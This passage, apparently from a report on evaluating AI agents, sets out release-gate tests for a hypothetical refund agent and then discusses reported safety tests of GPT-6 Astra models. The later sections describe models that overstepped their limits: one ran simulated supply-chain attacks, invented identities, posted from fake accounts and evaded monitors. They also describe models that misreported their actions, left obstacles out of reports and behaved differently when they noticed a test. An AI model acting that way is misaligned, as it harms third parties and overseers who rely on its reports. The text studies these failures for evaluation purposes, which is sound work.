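Some limits are too low to verify with any affordable test. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest class requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, the refund agent would need about 300,000 independent runs without a severe event to support that limit. With a separate task for each run, at €50 per task and €2 per run, the test would cost €15.6 million. For limits this low, the shop needs a safeguard that makes the event impossible or lets staff reverse it.

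### The gate applied to the refund agent

The shop and the evaluator agreed on three tests before the first run. A severe event here means a payment to the wrong person, and a check of every payment in the 1,000 runs found none.

| Measure | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate after human review | At least 75% | 70.5% | Failed |
| Fabrication with one tool fault per run | At most 5% | 17% | Failed |
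| Severe events | 95% upper bound below 0.5% | None, with an upper bound of 1.5% | Not shown |

The grader's original 80% would have passed the success test, but 40 hours of human reading changed the verdict to a fail. That failure is not certain, because with only 200 tasks the true success rate could be as high as about 77%. The agent clearly fails the fabrication test, because the lower end of the 95% interval is about 12%, more than twice the limit, even allowing for the five runs of each task tending to end the same way.

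An upper bound of 0.5% requires 3/0.005, or about 600, independent runs without a severe event. The agent completed 1,000 runs without one, but on only 200 tasks. Counting each task as one independent run gives a cautious bound of 3/200, or 1.5%. The agent may well be safe enough, but the shop can't know this yet, and the gate requires the developer to show it.

One severe event in 600 runs would raise the upper bound to about 0.8%. Extending the test to about 950 runs with no further severe events would bring it back to 0.5%. The gate should state in advance when the evaluator may add runs, because it is tempting to keep testing until the figure looks right. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Such a rule saves money if nobody changes it after seeing a bad result.

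### What the developer can do about each result

To address the success rate, the developer has to find out why the agent failed in about 295 runs, including the estimated 95 that the grader passed. If the training grader accepts the same kinds of failure, the developer should fix it before training the agent further. If the failures are concentrated in a few kinds of request, the harness can send those requests to staff. But then the gate must also require the agent to handle a minimum share of requests itself, or an agent that hands over nearly everything could pass.

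Fixing fabrication will probably take more than a new prompt. The agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested started at about the same rate, and they stayed above twice the 5% limit even with a second model supervising them and a code check. To prevent one common fabrication, the shop could have its own software, instead of the agent, send the confirmation once the payment is in the database.

For severe events, the evaluator can run the agent once on each of 400 additional tasks, which brings the total to 600 and costs €20,800 at the prices above. It may be cheaper to change the refund tool so that it sends money only to the account that paid for the order. The evaluator can then try to get around this block directly. However, a block covers only events that someone has thought of, and a customer who paid with a stolen card would still get the money.

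### Testing the repaired agent

If the developer trains the agent on the evaluator's tasks, the agent might pass them because it has memorized 200 answers, and nobody could tell this from real improvement. Tasks the developer has not seen also become less reliable when the evaluator reuses them across versions, because the developer will keep the versions that happen to do well on them. The evaluator can use old tasks for quick checks during repairs, but the deciding test needs new ones. For the refund agent, 200 new tasks would cost €10,000, and 1,000 clean runs plus 1,000 runs with faults would cost another €4,000, not including the cost of reading the results. The evaluator would also have to pay for the extra tasks for the limit on severe events, because the old version's runs without a severe event are weak evidence about the new version.

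Repeated attempts also make a lucky pass more likely. Suppose an agent that is slightly too weak has a 10% chance of passing. If the developer submits it five times without improving it, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

The gate can limit the number of attempts or require a clearer margin on each new one. The evaluator should also report the failed attempts, so that readers don't mistake a later attempt for the first.

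Results can go out of date after a pass too. Brundage and colleagues recommend new reviews after major changes and serious incidents, together with automatic monitoring of settings that change quickly. For the refund agent, this could mean:

| What changes | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The policy, through further training or a new model | Everything, on fresh tasks |
| The prompt, the retry rules or the context handling | A sample of whole tasks, the fault tests and the budget tests |
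| A tool's schema or behaviour | Every task and fault test that uses the tool |
| The agent's permissions or payment limits | The limit on severe events |
| The returns rules | All tasks whose correct outcome changes |
| Nothing in the agent, but customers write about new problems | Recent sessions, by replay |

A small change can have large effects, so these are minimum tests. If the agent's results on the sample are clearly worse than before, the evaluator should repeat the full test. The contract should also require the developer to announce changes, because a model the shop uses over a network can change without visible sign.

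A familiar model can become a different product when it runs in a new harness. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra, and added an appendix about them to the model's system card. A model that works unattended all day has more chances to exceed its instructions than one that answers a question and stops.

### A limited rollout

Even a fresh test uses simulated customers and a limited number of tasks, so the evaluation should include the first weeks of real use. OpenAI initially restricted GPT-6 Astra's use inside the company and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, outside the company, the model went first to a limited set of organisations and was due to reach paying users "in the coming days". A few days of use can reveal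 common faults, but rare ones take many more sessions to appear.

The shop could start by having the agent handle one request in 20, with staff approving each refund and message. Staff should record what the agent proposed before they correct it, so that the data include its mistakes. The evaluator then compares these records with its written pre-release predictions, using the same definitions for both, as Williams and colleagues did for ChatGPT.

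Suppose the repaired agent passes the gate and the evaluator predicts false messages in 2% of real requests. If that prediction is right, the shop should see about 20 in 1,000 requests, and usually between 12 and 29. If staff find 40, the customers or tools may differ from those in the test, or the agent may have recognised the test and behaved better in it. The shop should stop expanding the rollout until it knows the cause. The rollout also adds evidence about severe events, since requests from different customers are mostly independent. If 3,000 such requests pass without a payment to the wrong person, the upper bound on the rate of these payments falls to 0.1%.

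Rabanser and colleagues warn that companies could use reliability scores to justify releasing an agent too early. A release gate can be misused in the same way if a company treats a pass as proof of safety and stops monitoring the agent.

### GPT-6 Astra, tested without its safeguards

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks before its public release on 3 September 2026. In these attacks, an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people then install. In the simulation, the model completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

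Vague instructions explain at most part of this. After AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A real user might have said no, so attacks could be less frequent when a person answers.

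The 29.2% rate comes from a test without important parts of the model's production harness. AISI had switched off the classifiers meant to block cyberattacks, and OpenAI's product also monitors all of the model's tool use for misaligned behaviour. These safeguards may not reduce the rate to zero, because OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage. Running the same tasks again with the safeguards on would have shown how much they help.

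According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI still thinks the model could attempt such attacks outside a simulation. Agents have already taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of AISI's routine cyber evaluations, and AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack.

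OpenAI's own tests gave a more favourable comparison. The company reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol. In its simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by a company that sells software security. That is about 0.06% and 0.13% of tasks.

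Both sets of results can be right because OpenAI simulated coding tasks from inside the company, while AISI built situations that gave the model an opportunity to attack. An agent can cause less trouble in ordinary use and still be more dangerous when such an opportunity arises. If the gate had only required Astra to do better than Sol, Astra would have passed on OpenAI's measure and failed on AISI's. Both models would have failed a fixed limit of no completed attacks in AISI's simulation.

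OpenAI decided to release the model. AISI published its findings on 28 September, 25 days later, so the first customers had to choose without them.

AISI also reported on a later test in December, and its report shows how an evaluator can state such mismatches. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in every completed run, again with safeguards off. AISI listed what made the task easier than a real attack, including the lack of a security team and a router error that gave the models a better starting position than intended. It also listed what could have produced stronger results, such as a bigger budget or human guidance. Readers can then judge whether each difference raises or lowers the result.

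### GPT-6.1 Astra, held back by its developer

On 28 September, the day AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. OpenAI based the decision on its own tests. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do without checking back, and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

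The new version had also improved in one respect. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. The developer of the refund agent could face the same trade-off if a new version handed fewer cases to staff but told more customers that a missing refund was on its way. Averaging the two changes could make that version look better than the old one.

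The decision appears to have rested at least partly on a comparison with the model's predecessor. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse in two safety evaluations, but the newspaper's report did not name them. Without the tests, figures and limits, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI followed a rule it had set beforehand or made a judgement after seeing the results. They also can't tell how closely the tested agent matched the planned product. The decision does show that a developer will sometimes give up a planned launch over its own findings, even when competition is strong.

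OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it held back GPT-6.1, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The system card, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more evaluation awareness. Inaccurate reporting to users was one of the two reasons OpenAI had given for holding back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have reported much more accurately than GPT-6.1 but less accurately than GPT-6, and a published limit on inaccurate reporting would have let outsiders see whether it was good enough.
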